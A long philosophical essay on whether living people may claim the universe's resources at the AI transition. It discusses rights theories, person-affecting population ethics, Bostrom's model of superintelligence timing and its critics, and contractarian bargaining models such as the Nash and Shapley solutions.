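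Steiner argues that the unborn have no right to a share. According to Skillington (2018), in *Changing Perspectives on Natural Resource Heritage, Human Rights, and Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner's reason is that a right must be enforceable, and nobody can enforce a right before she exists. The person with the right and the person with the duty must exist at the same time. Steiner and Wilfred Beckerman, who takes a similar view, allow that we may have some moral responsibility towards future people, but say this would not give those people a right.

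One reply is that rights protect interests, whether or not their holders can enforce them. In Skillington's version, which draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, future generations have a right to a resource if their interest in it is strong enough to impose a duty on people now. This seems more plausible than Steiner's view when the stakes are high. Mazor imagines a supernatural being that offers to cure five Americans of a deadly disease if their government binds itself to sacrifice a particular person a hundred years from now. The government couldn't justify accepting by pointing out that the victim hasn't been born.

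Steiner's argument also doesn't justify permanent ownership by the living. At most, it shows that a woman who will be born in 2300 has no claim today. Once born, she will be alive at the same time as whoever owns the galaxies then, and can demand an equal share from them. Requiring claims to be enforceable is also a problem for the owners, since a living person has no more power over a galaxy a billion light years away than an unborn person does.

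Mazor would include future people from the start. He proposes dividing property rights to the natural world equally, which need not mean cutting it into pieces. In his simplest example, Al lives before Bea in a world with a canyon that he could mine for gold worth 1,500 nuggets, destroying its beauty. If access to the intact canyon is worth 2,000 nuggets to each of them, Al must leave it alone. If access is worth only 500 to each, he may mine the canyon after enjoying the view, but must give Bea 1,000 nuggets to make their shares equal. If four people come after Al instead of one, and access is still worth 500 to each, the intact canyon is worth 2,000 nuggets to them in total. That is more than the gold, so he may not mine it. A galaxy could support far more than five generations, so this reasoning would rarely let the first generation use it up.

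Strict equality can be cruel, though. In Mazor's example, Adam and Ben divide 200 units of manna. Ben is rich, while Adam will die unless he gets at least 120 units, and an equal division gives him 100. Mazor therefore allows departures from equal shares. The case for a departure grows stronger with the good it would do and weaker with how much the share matters to the person who would lose it. Adam gets his 120 units, but Ben may well keep the other 80.

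Mazor starts from equality because owning yourself is worth little if other people own everything you need. He imagines a woman called Healthy who fully owns her body but may breathe only if she gives a kidney to a man called Sick. That is obviously unacceptable, so he concludes that each person must also have a protected share of nature. That share can't depend on who comes first, or Sick could claim Healthy's air just by making plans for it before she did.

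This would allow living people who are poor or dying to take more than an equal share of the cosmic endowment if they needed it, since losing a few stars would barely affect later beings. The living still could not take everything, because later beings would lose a lot and most of the gains would go to people who already had enough.

Equal division requires estimating how many people there will be. Mazor points out that executors already cope with this when someone leaves an estate to grandchildren who may not have been born yet. The comparison is weaker for digital minds. Few families would have more children to get a larger share of an estate, but someone with enough computers could create a million extra claimants in an afternoon, so equal shares would need some limit on creating claimants.

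### Claiming early and racing to claim

A practical argument for recognizing early claims doesn't require anyone to deserve anything. Nozick lists the benefits of private property: it puts resources in the hands of people who can use them well, lets them experiment without asking permission, and encourages some of them to save resources to sell in the future. Someone with a secure title to Andromeda could leave its gas unused for a trillion years if it would be worth more then. Capitalism Magazine adds that the prospect of ownership would get Mars developed sooner, but there is no similar hurry to develop galaxies.

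If people get a galaxy by reaching it first, however, they have a reason to use whatever resources it takes to win. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models how such a race could unfold over many generations. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards others. Nobody enforces property rights in places that no one has reached, so each oasis goes to the first arrival. Colonists who stay to build a lasting civilization fall behind those who put everything into the next launch, and eventually only the fastest remain at the frontier. There, on average, just one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found a new colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

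In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) is less worried about the resources spent on the journey. Trips between galaxies are so long that selection has few generations of colonists to act on, and fast probes use few resources compared with what they can reach. But he warns that rivals who have reached the maximum speed might keep launching probes as lottery tickets, which could use up any amount of resources. Colonists might also use up their claimed resources too early. Sandberg cites earlier work suggesting that resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times more in the far future, so a conflict that led people to burn them now could waste nearly all of their potential value.

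A race would not favour living people as a group, either, because most of the world's 8 billion people would not belong to a competing side. Sandberg finds that if two sides can see each other's plans, the one with more resources takes everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The poorer side needs surprise or a better strategy. In one of his examples, the richer side heads straight for a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer side would need 361 years to go directly, but gets there in 214 by gathering resources from nearby stars first.

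Hanson's wildfire depends on the absence of enforceable property rights, so it counts against letting the first arrival take everything, but not against assigning galaxies in advance. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Forethought considers it unclear how much a race would waste, but suggests preventing one by having every probe carry an AI "nightwatchman" that would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources or breaking rules against racing. If that worked, an owner could wait as long as she liked before visiting her galaxy. The people writing the nightwatchman's rules would have to choose the owners before anyone arrived, so they would need a reason other than who got there first.

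## Ethics that counts only existing people

Whoever assigns the galaxies before anyone reaches them could favour living people because nobody else exists yet, and a person who is never born can't miss having a galaxy. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist, includes several views that make this reasoning a general principle.

Presentism counts only the people alive at the time of a choice, while necessitarianism counts only those who will exist whichever option we choose. Both are person-affecting views, most of which start from the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If life begins at birth, presentism excludes a baby due next month, but necessitarianism includes her because she will be born however people divide the galaxies. At the current birth rate, about 100 million people are, like her, conceived but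 not yet born.

### Whether failing to exist is a loss

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote an early defence of this kind of view in 1967. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* quotes Narveson's later slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Thornley, who rejects such views, explains their appeal with a choice between two charities. A donation of $4,500 would save a child from malaria and give her another 70 years of good life. The same money spent on preventing nuclear war would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second donation would add 700 years of good life on average, ten times as much as saving the child. Many people would save the child anyway, because she exists and nearly all of the others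 may never exist.

*How important is population ethics* (2014) gives the example of Linda, who would have had a happy life if Lucia and Leo had conceived her, but they never meet. The argument that this is no loss has two parts. First, existing can't be better for Linda than never existing, because then never existing would be worse for her, and if she never exists, there is nobody for it to be worse for. Second, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Together these imply that a world with Linda is no better than a world without her.

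The first part is plausible, although some philosophers dispute it. The second is easier to doubt. According to *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, happiness, friendship and knowledge are good, and happy people bring more of them into the world. If so, the world can be missing something valuable even though Linda hasn't lost anything. The argument also has the ugly implication that creating someone who will spend her whole life in agony would make nothing worse, because if existence can't be better for a happy person than never existing, it presumably can't be worse for a miserable one.

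Adding up happiness without regard to who has it also has ugly results. *Repugnance and replacement* notes that many theories, including some person-affecting ones, in principle endorse killing people with excellent lives to replace them with much happier beings. Presentism and strict, or "narrow", necessitarianism do not. This may reassure people who worry that AI will replace humanity.

Suppose, then, that Linda has lost nothing. If living people used every galaxy and nobody else was ever born, no one would have a complaint. But people who are born later might still have a complaint if they got nothing, depending on how we resolve a puzzle about who they would be.

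### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous in the 1980s. One of his cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls Depletion, concerns a community that chooses to use up its resources instead of conserving them. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Each person grows from a particular egg and a particular sperm. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child.
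2. Big decisions change who meets whom and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that Erasmus, the student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies.
3. These differences spread. After a couple of centuries, everyone alive under the policy of depletion is someone who would never have been born under the policy of conservation.
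4. These people are poor because of depletion, but their lives are still worth living.
5. Conservation would not have made them richer. They would not have existed, and other people would have been born instead.
6. Depletion is therefore not worse for any of them, and it was better for the people who chose it.
7. If a choice can be wrong only when it is worse for someone, the community did nothing wrong.

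Most people find the last step very hard to accept, but it isn't obvious which earlier step to give up. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* makes the same point about climate change. A policy to cut carbon emissions would change when people conceive children, and therefore who lives in the future.

Dividing the universe would surely affect people's family plans more than a student exchange does. A couple who learn they own five galaxies may have children sooner, later or with other people. Within a few generations, almost everyone born would exist only because of the division that living people chose.

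Digital minds don't grow from eggs, so this account of identity doesn't apply to them directly. If a company would run exactly the same program under either division, it might create the same mind in both cases, and that mind would then count as someone who exists either way. A mind with a different design or different early experiences might be someone else.

### Three ways a division could affect later beings

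Suppose living people can either take everything or keep a tenth and reserve the rest for people born later. The implications of presentism and necessitarianism depend on how this choice affects who is born later.

| What the choice changes | If the living take everything | If the living keep a tenth | Presentism | Necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many later people exist | Nobody else is born | A trillion rich people | Only the living count | Only the living count |
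| Which later people exist | A trillion poor people | A different trillion, who are rich | Only the living count | Only the living count |
| Only their shares | A trillion poor people | The same trillion, but rich | Only the living count | Everyone counts |

In the first case, the trillion extra people exist only if the living make room for them, so necessitarianism gives their happiness no weight. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares existing people who might oppose a large future, because they fear it would lower their own welfare, with residents who fight new housing in their neighbourhood. Thornley distinguishes "hard" person-affecting views, which forbid harming existing people in order to create happy ones, from "soft" views, which can permit it if the new lives are good enough. Neither kind ever requires it. (If the living can't use nine tenths of the universe, giving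 it up costs them nothing and these views don't object, but whether they could use it all is a separate question.)

The second case is Parfit's puzzle on a larger scale. If the living had taken less, the poor trillion would never have existed, and a different trillion people would have been born rich. The poor therefore can't complain that they would otherwise have been rich. Narrow necessitarianism counts neither group, so it lets the living take everything, even if the poor people's lives are only barely worth living. This is much harder to accept than the first case, because a trillion people will actually be born poor into a universe that other people own.

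In the third case, the same people will be born either way, so necessitarianism counts them fully, though none of them is alive yet. Presentism still leaves them out. With the population fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary one of fair shares. *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size* (Tungodden and Vallentyne 2006) discusses a theory that first rules out wasteful options, meaning those that could be improved for some without a loss to anyone, even if people swapped places. It then picks the most equal of the rest. If the resources are equally useful to everyone, the 8 billion living people would get about 0.8% of the endowment between them, so keeping even a tenth would be too much.

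Among humans, the third case is rare and covers pregnancies already under way and perhaps some frozen embryos. It might also cover aliens. If a civilization lives a billion light years away, nothing people do here can affect who is born there for the next billion years, so its members will exist whatever we decide. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist, but if they do, and they live long enough for our probes to reach them, necessitarianism gives them as much weight as people on Earth.

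Nearly every realistic division of the universe's resources would change how many later humans exist and which ones. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Unlike the arguments from risk and work, it therefore supports exclusive ownership for the living, at least as long as more resources would make them better off.

### Claims that arrive later

Like Steiner's theory of rights, these views exclude future people only until they exist. Once a woman born in 2100 is alive, presentism and necessitarianism count her as much as anyone who lived through the transition. A presentist judge who reconsidered the division at that point could well take galaxies from the first owners and give them to people born since.

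So the same principle can imply that the living should take everything and, later, that the next generation should take much of it back. The first generation could prevent this only by making its ownership irreversible. It would then be using its temporary status as the only people who count to overrule a later decision that its own principle would support.

A presentist could reply that people can act only on the reasons they have at the time. But living people can already foresee these claims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we can violate people's future rights now by damaging the interests those rights will protect.

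The non-identity problem complicates this, since a poor person in 2300 may exist only because of the division of resources that made her poor. The encyclopedia distinguishes a strong person-affecting view, on which an act harms her only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, from a weak one, which looks at how the act treats the people who come to exist. On the weak view, she might be wronged if her life falls below some decent threshold, even if no other choice could have given her a better life. This would guarantee later beings at least a minimum, and possibly much more if the threshold depended on what other people had.

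### Bostrom's model of when to build

Counting only living people also affects how much danger they should accept to reach the transition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when they would want superintelligent AI if only the length and quality of their own lives mattered. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

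His simplest model assumes that without superintelligence people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

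(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result is very sensitive to how people value those extra years. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He therefore lets extra years bring diminishing returns, using a curve from health economics on which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, not 35 times. He also considers people who care less about later years of their own lives. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years at full value, against 18 for the original 40. Applying his formulas to a choice between launching now and never launching gives these limits:

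| What success would bring | Highest risk at which launching still comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with diminishing returns | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good as life now, discounted at 3% | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing returns as well | 61% |
| Only 60 years of life, with no discounting | 33% |

All of these are far above the 5% or 10% that many AI researchers estimate. But "now or never" is an artificial choice, because people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In the next model, safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while about 2.5% of people die waiting. With *m₀* as the current death rate, *m₁* as the death rate after a successful launch and *r* as the rate at which the danger falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

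*p*\* = (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is better to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and launching immediately if it starts at 10%. An early launch can also be better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

In Bostrom's later models, safety work can speed up once researchers can study the actual system. The best policy is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Diminishing returns lengthen the wait, while giving priority to the worse off shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if deployment goes badly, and many of them can't wait for the risk to fall.

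Bostrom explicitly leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes everyone who might ever live, for future work. He also excludes what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds with moral status. Together, these exclusions remove nearly all later beings from the paper's analysis.

The model also concerns when to build superintelligence, not who should own what it makes possible. Bostrom says broader questions of distribution are outside the paper's scope. The long lives in his model come from better medicine, which doesn't require owning a galaxy. Someone could accept his conclusions about timing and still think later beings should get nearly all the stars.

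In the model, everyone alive gets the medicine, but one commenter doubted that this would happen. If only a tenth of people got it and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the 97% limit would fall to 77%. For those who didn't get the medicine, who could easily include the girl in Azerbaijan, any risk at all would make the gamble a bad one.

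### Barnett's case and the dispute over the model

Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI, thinks policy should usually aim to benefit the billions of people alive today and those who will soon exist. One of his reasons is that nobody can predict the very long run. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, so he thinks it would be foolish to demand serious sacrifices from living people for the sake of effects a billion years away.

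Barnett also objects to giving each potential person significant weight. More than 10²³ of them might one day live, so the 8 billion people alive today would count for almost nothing by comparison, and he calls a morality that treats them that way "ghastly". Finally, he argues that AIs that killed humanity could go on to build their own civilization. The catastrophe would then be the death of everyone alive, which is terrible, but not the loss of the whole future. He weighs those deaths against the lives that AI could save.

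Barnett would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one. Both judgments make sense if only living people count. Cutting the risk by ten points would save an expected 800 million lives, while about 62 million people die in a year. Cutting it by one point would save an expected 80 million, while about 620 million people die in a decade at Bostrom's daily rate (Barnett puts the decade's deaths at nearly a billion).

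These are reasonable arguments about how fast to build AI, but they do much less to show that living people should own the results. The distant future is generally hard to predict, but permanent ownership by the living would fairly predictably leave everyone else with less. The problem of enormous numbers also changes when the question is how to divide resources. Adding up everyone's happiness could require a living person to sacrifice nearly everything for strangers, whereas equal shares would give her as much as anyone else. If an AI civilization would be valuable enough to make human extinction less of a loss to the future, its members would presumably have claims to resources too.

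Bostrom's paper dismayed Häggström, who objects in *Full speed ahead!* to its "single-minded focus on people alive today". He calls the passage that sets later generations aside a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions policymakers may take literally. He also thinks the model gets living people wrong, because many of them care about future generations. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a life of a thousand years. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

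Several commenters made similar complaints when Bostrom posted the paper online. One compared its perspective to that of a sociopath who doesn't mind killing other people to avoid his own death. Another found this unfair, since many people who hold person-affecting views are trying to be altruistic but doubt that altruism includes creating more happy people.

A commenter made a more useful criticism by changing the model to assume that living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, which allows a longer wait before launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launch comes after about nine years in the original model, with a 32% chance of killing everyone. With the commenter's change, it comes after about 22 years, with a 16% chance. This modest concern for later people halves the risk, so much of the original result depends on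 assuming that living people have no such concern.

Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the fraction of people who die rather than the chance that everyone does. On the simple model, killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is as good as a 97% chance of killing everybody. Most people would find the first option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants.

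Bostrom replied that the 97% figure only indicates when launching raises life expectancy. It is not a recommendation, and the simple model ignores inequality and diminishing returns. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes are the same by some measure. He wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but he thinks it is worth working out because it could be part of a better and more complicated view. His earlier papers worked out the impersonal perspective in the same way.

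Bostrom also pointed out that governments usually take an even narrower view than the one in his model, since they spend little on the distant future and care relatively little about people in other countries. His critic answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. The critic has the stronger case on one point, because caring less about future people, as most of us do, is very different from not minding whether there are any. But Bostrom is right that working out the consequences of a view doesn't commit anyone to it, and he repeatedly says in his paper that it doesn't support any particular policy.

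### Objections and the best answers

The simplest objection to presentism is that it excludes victims who will certainly exist. Suppose a builder knows that a nursery will collapse on the children inside it in 130 years. No one alive today will be hurt, so under presentism the only thing wrong is any distress the thought causes people now. Necessitarianism does better because it counts the children if they would have been born anyway, but it excludes them if the decision to build the nursery affects which children are born. The weak person-affecting view gives the best answer, since it allows the children a complaint about what happens to them whether or not they would otherwise have existed. It also allows later beings a complaint about how the universe is divided.

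Thornley describes someone called Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If people whose existence depends on her choice don't count, she has acted wrongly, which is absurd. Most defenders of person-affecting views respond with an asymmetry, on which bad lives count against creating people but good lives don't count in favour. Many prospective parents likewise feel no duty to have a happy child but would avoid having one who would suffer terribly.

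The asymmetry is hard to justify because it requires existence to be bad for the miserable without being good for the happy. Even so, it is far more plausible than ignoring suffering. It would allow living people to leave the galaxies empty, but not to fill them with beings whose lives were dreadful for lack of resources.

The non-identity problem is harder. "Wide" person-affecting views try to solve it by treating different possible people as counterparts. Thornley's example is a choice between creating Healthy, who would have a welfare of 100, and Unhealthy, who would have a welfare of 1. A narrow view permits either. A wide view treats them as if they were one person who could be better or worse off, so it requires creating Healthy. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) also adopted a wide principle, under which a choice can be wrong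 even if it is worse for nobody.

Pairing people like this gives the right answer about Depletion, but it undermines the claim of the living. If a trillion people will exist either way, a wide view matches each person who would be poor with one who would be rich, and the second case in the table becomes like the third. Only people without a counterpart are still excluded. If 100 billion people would be born under one division and a trillion under the other, 100 billion of them would count, which is more than twelve times the number of living people. Wide views are also hard to reconcile with the idea that this family of views started from, since creating Healthy is not better for anyone than creating Unhealthy.

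Someone could accept all the awkward results instead. A commenter on *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* argues that every ethical theory needs some starting assumptions, and that for some people the person-affecting intuition is strong enough to be one. This is a fair point, though a limited one, and the rival theories have awkward results too. A theory that simply adds up happiness, for example, could require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living for a less than one-in-a-million chance of securing a long and happy future for humanity.

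But the intuition is strongest about whether to create people, and much weaker about how to treat them once they exist. A mixed view could respect this by giving existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. If each doubling of a person's resources does her the same amount of good, the best division gives people shares in proportion to their weights. If 8 trillion people will live later and each living person counts a hundred times as much as one of them, the living together get about 9% of the endowment. For the living to get half, each would have to count a thousand times as much as a later person.

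## Bargains among those able to bargain

Someone could care a great deal about later beings and still think that those beings have no claims of justice. Mutual-advantage contractarianism holds that justice consists of terms from which every party gains. Later beings can't yet offer or withhold anything, so the theory seems to leave living people free to divide the universe among themselves.

### From Hume to Gauthier

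The philosopher David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that justice is useful only in certain circumstances. Goods must be scarcer than air, so that people need property, but not so scarce that people are starving and stop respecting it. People must also be selfish enough to quarrel over things, decent enough to keep an agreement, and roughly equal in power. Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently, but that they could have no rights or property.

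The philosopher David Gauthier developed the best-known modern version of the theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show anyone who asks why they should be moral that it is in their own interest. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, explains the idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Gauthier's solution is for each to commit to keeping quiet if he has good reason to think the other will too. For Gauthier, morality consists of commitments like this, together with principles for dividing what people gain by cooperating.

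This gives rivals at the AI transition a reason not to race or fight over galaxies, since they could agree on a division and avoid the losses a conflict would cause. The theory also has implications for how large each share should be.

### Dividing 100 stars

Suppose two living people, Maya and Tom, can settle 100 stars if they cooperate. If they fail to agree, Maya will get only 10 and Tom, who has better probes, will get 20. The mathematician John Nash showed that a few plausible conditions on a bargain lead to a single solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If Maya gets *x* stars, Tom gets 100 − *x*, and the product is

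(*x* − 10)(100 − *x* − 20) = (*x* − 10)(80 − *x*)

This is zero when *x* is 10 or 80 and largest halfway between, at 45. Maya therefore gets 45 stars and Tom gets 55. Each gains 35, and Tom ends up with more only because he had the better fallback. (Gauthier used a different rule, which compares the concessions each side makes, but it gives the same answer here if every star is worth the same to its owner.)

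A third person, Zoe, will be born in a hundred years and can neither help nor hinder the other two. Nash's formula would give her a third of the gains, about 23 stars, because it assumes that every party can block the deal, which Zoe can't. The Shapley value is more suitable because it bases each person's share on what they contribute. To calculate it, we add the parties one at a time, record how much each increases the total, and average each party's results over every possible order.

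| Order of joining | Maya adds | Tom adds | Zoe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, Tom, Zoe | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Maya, Zoe, Tom | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Zoe, Maya, Tom | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Tom, Maya, Zoe | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Tom, Zoe, Maya | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Zoe, Tom, Maya | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **45** | **55** | **0** |

Maya and Tom get the same shares as before, and Zoe gets nothing. She would still get nothing if she needed a star to survive, or if there were a trillion people like her.

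### Narveson's theorem

Jan Narveson, who coined the slogan about making people happy, accepts this conclusion. Narveson, in *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations*, calls his case an "impossibility theorem". By a right he means a claim that others may force us to respect, for example through taxes, which is different from something it would be kind to do. His main argument goes roughly like this:

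1. We owe people things because we have made agreements with them or because they have done something for us.
2. Nobody can make an agreement with a person who doesn't exist, or receive a benefit from her.
3. Whether she ever exists is up to people alive now, and by the time she does, they will be gone.
4. Living people therefore owe future generations nothing, although parents do have duties to a child once they have one.

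Narveson tells of an Austrian playwright who was asked why he did nothing for future generations and replied by asking what they had ever done for him. Narveson himself wants future people to flourish, and thinks most of us do too. He expects ordinary affection to be enough, since parents look after their children, who will look after theirs. Later beings would then depend on what earlier ones chose to give them.

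Premise 1 is doubtful, and Narveson himself accepts a general duty not to injure people, which doesn't depend on an agreement. He responds that future people will be able to protect themselves because they will know much more than we do. If someone plants a time bomb today, he argues, its intended victims will have learned to defuse it before it is due to go off. He also argues that resources depend on knowledge, since sand was worth almost nothing until people learned to make computer chips from it.

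From this he derives a second, more practical theorem. If a practice threatens to make the planet uninhabitable in a few hundred years, but the world looks much the same from one year to the next, then we should do nothing about it now except research, because acting would certainly burden living people for a very uncertain benefit.

This is too complacent even about Earth. Narveson says melting ice in Greenland will take about 800,000 years to endanger major cities, but the calculation he cites is for the complete disappearance of the ice cap, and coastal cities would flood long before that. The argument is weaker still for galaxies. Better technology can replace oil, but it can't add to the matter within reach. Later beings also wouldn't necessarily know more than the owners, who might still be alive and have equally advanced technology. And the universe could be divided quickly, so the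 theorem wouldn't apply to its division. If anything, Narveson's confidence in future knowledge is a reason to leave the galaxies unclaimed for now.

### The chain of generations

Gauthier believed his theory could protect future people. He pointed out that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Everyone deals with people older and younger than themselves, and those dealings might link us to people we will never meet.

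Arrhenius illustrates this with a family. You want your daughter to care for you when you are old. She knows that your nephew, who isn't born yet, will care for her in turn only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If you don't set that money aside for him, she will save her own money for her old age and spend none of it on you. If paying for care would cost you more than £10,000, you are better off saving for the nephew, even if you die before he is born.

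Heath (1997) develops the idea as a repeated game in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*. In Arrhenius's simplified version, four people share a cornfield. Each lives for 80 years, and every 20 years the oldest dies and someone new is born, so everyone plays four rounds. If *x* people work in a round, each worker gets 2*x* and each shirker gets 2*x* + 3, so everyone gets 3 if nobody works.

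The oldest person always shirks, because nobody can punish her afterwards. The others work unless someone has shirked before her last round, in which case everyone stops working for good. If everyone follows this rule, each person gets 6 in each of her first three rounds and 9 in her last, for a total of 27. If she shirks in her first round, she gets 7 in that round and 3 in each of the next three, for a total of 16.

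Suppose people in the first round can use a fertilizer that raises that year's harvest but permanently ruins the soil from the fifth round on. Nobody will work in the fifth round, so people in the fourth have no future cooperation to lose and will shirk too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The first generation is therefore better off committing not to use the fertilizer. Heath emphasizes that this conclusion requires only self-interest and the assumption that future generations will be rational, not a duty to posterity. It also holds if the game eventually ends, as long as nobody knows when.

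Arrhenius doubts this kind of backward reasoning, which also seems to prove that a teacher can never give a surprise exam. (It can't be on Friday, because by then the class would expect it, so it can't be on Thursday either, and so on.) He also finds three ways in which the first generation could exploit later ones even if the reasoning is sound:

- It could do temporary damage. If the soil recovers in the sixth round, people born before then get 22 by keeping to the arrangement and at most 17 by breaking it early, so they put up with the lost harvest.
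- It could leave later people almost nothing. If working pays 3.01 and not working pays 3, they will still work.
- It could make their alternative worse. If the damage means that people who don't cooperate get 0, later people will cooperate for 1.

Owners of the universe could use the last two methods together. If they claimed every galaxy, a newborn who rejected their terms would have nothing, so she would have reason to accept almost any offer.

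Heath answers that later generations could threaten to reject any unfair policy. He argues that game theory alone doesn't determine which threats are reasonable, so the theorist may add a rule for sharing the gains fairly. Arrhenius replies that it would be irrational for people who care only about their own payoffs to reject a small benefit. And if the fairness rule alone settles how the gains are shared, the theory no longer derives justice from self-interest.

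Both replies seem right, and the chain protects later beings much less than Gauthier hoped.

### Longer lives and a single division

Any protection the chain offers depends on people growing old. Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, uses retirement as his main example. Younger people do the work that feeds and houses pensioners, though pensioners may think they are living on their savings. Younger people could also refuse to honour those savings, for instance by letting inflation destroy their value. Each generation of workers supports the retired and expects the next to do the same. If medicine ended ageing and AI did the work, nobody would need this support.

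Longer lives would help later beings, because people who lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, would share the world with dozens of later generations, and some of those descendants might become powerful enough to be worth treating well. But longer lives would also make temporary exploitation easier, because people with many good centuries ahead of them would have too much to lose by ending cooperation. In Arrhenius's model, the first generation can get away with damage that lasts for up to two generations fewer than the number alive at once. If a new generation arrives every 20 years and four are alive at once, the damage can last for two generations, or 40 years. If everyone lived for 1,400 years, 70 generations would be alive at once, and the damage could last for 1,360 years.

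Automation threatens the chain more than long life does. In the cornfield, each new worker adds 2 to everyone's payoff, so the others are worse off if she stops working. If machines grow the corn, she can no longer make the others worse off by stopping.

In Heath's account, generations enforce fairness by threatening to stop cooperating in later rounds. Allocating everything at once would end this chain of cooperation, because a permanent division leaves no later rounds. The owners might still need digital minds to run their galaxies, and those minds could go on strike. But a designer who foresaw this could try to build minds that would never want to strike.

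Corvino, in *Why we need future generations*, defends a more direct kind of reciprocity, in which living people already benefit from the expectation that others will follow them. Many investments, for example, would be worth much less if everyone knew there would be no customers in fifty years. This gives living people a reason to want successors but not much reason to be generous to them, since future people can't bargain for better terms by threatening not to be born.

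### Power and fairness

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, rejected the idea that justice depends on bargaining power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a person can have a valid claim of justice against someone she can neither harm nor benefit. The bargain between Maya and Tom shows the appeal of his view. If Tom built faster probes and could get 60 stars without her, his share under Nash's solution would rise from 55 to 75 and hers would fall to 25. Maya would have done nothing to deserve less, and it is odd to call both divisions just.

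Gauthier tried to limit this problem by excluding fallbacks that people obtain by making others worse off, so a robber can't bargain with his loot. That helps people whom others would coerce, but not people with nothing to offer. Narveson concedes that newborn babies have no bargaining power, and Arrhenius finds it bizarre to apply the idea of a contract to children. Gauthier himself accepted that the unborn and some people with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

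The AI transition could put most of humanity in the same position. Once AI is better than people at nearly all work, a person who owns no stock and lives in a weak country may have as little to bargain with as Zoe. The girl in Azerbaijan would probably be such a person. Her relatives or government might insist on a share of the resources for her, but only if they had some power of their own. Zoe might also have living friends who would insist on a share for her.

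Powerful AI systems would qualify, though. Suppose that Zoe is replaced by an AI that can't settle any stars alone, but would raise the total to 400 if Maya and Tom both worked with it. Its Shapley value is 100 stars, and Maya and Tom get 145 and 155. The calculation is the same whether or not the AI is conscious. The theory favours living people only while they are powerful. If the AI later learned to settle all 400 stars by itself and could keep Maya and Tom from settling any, their shares would fall to zero.

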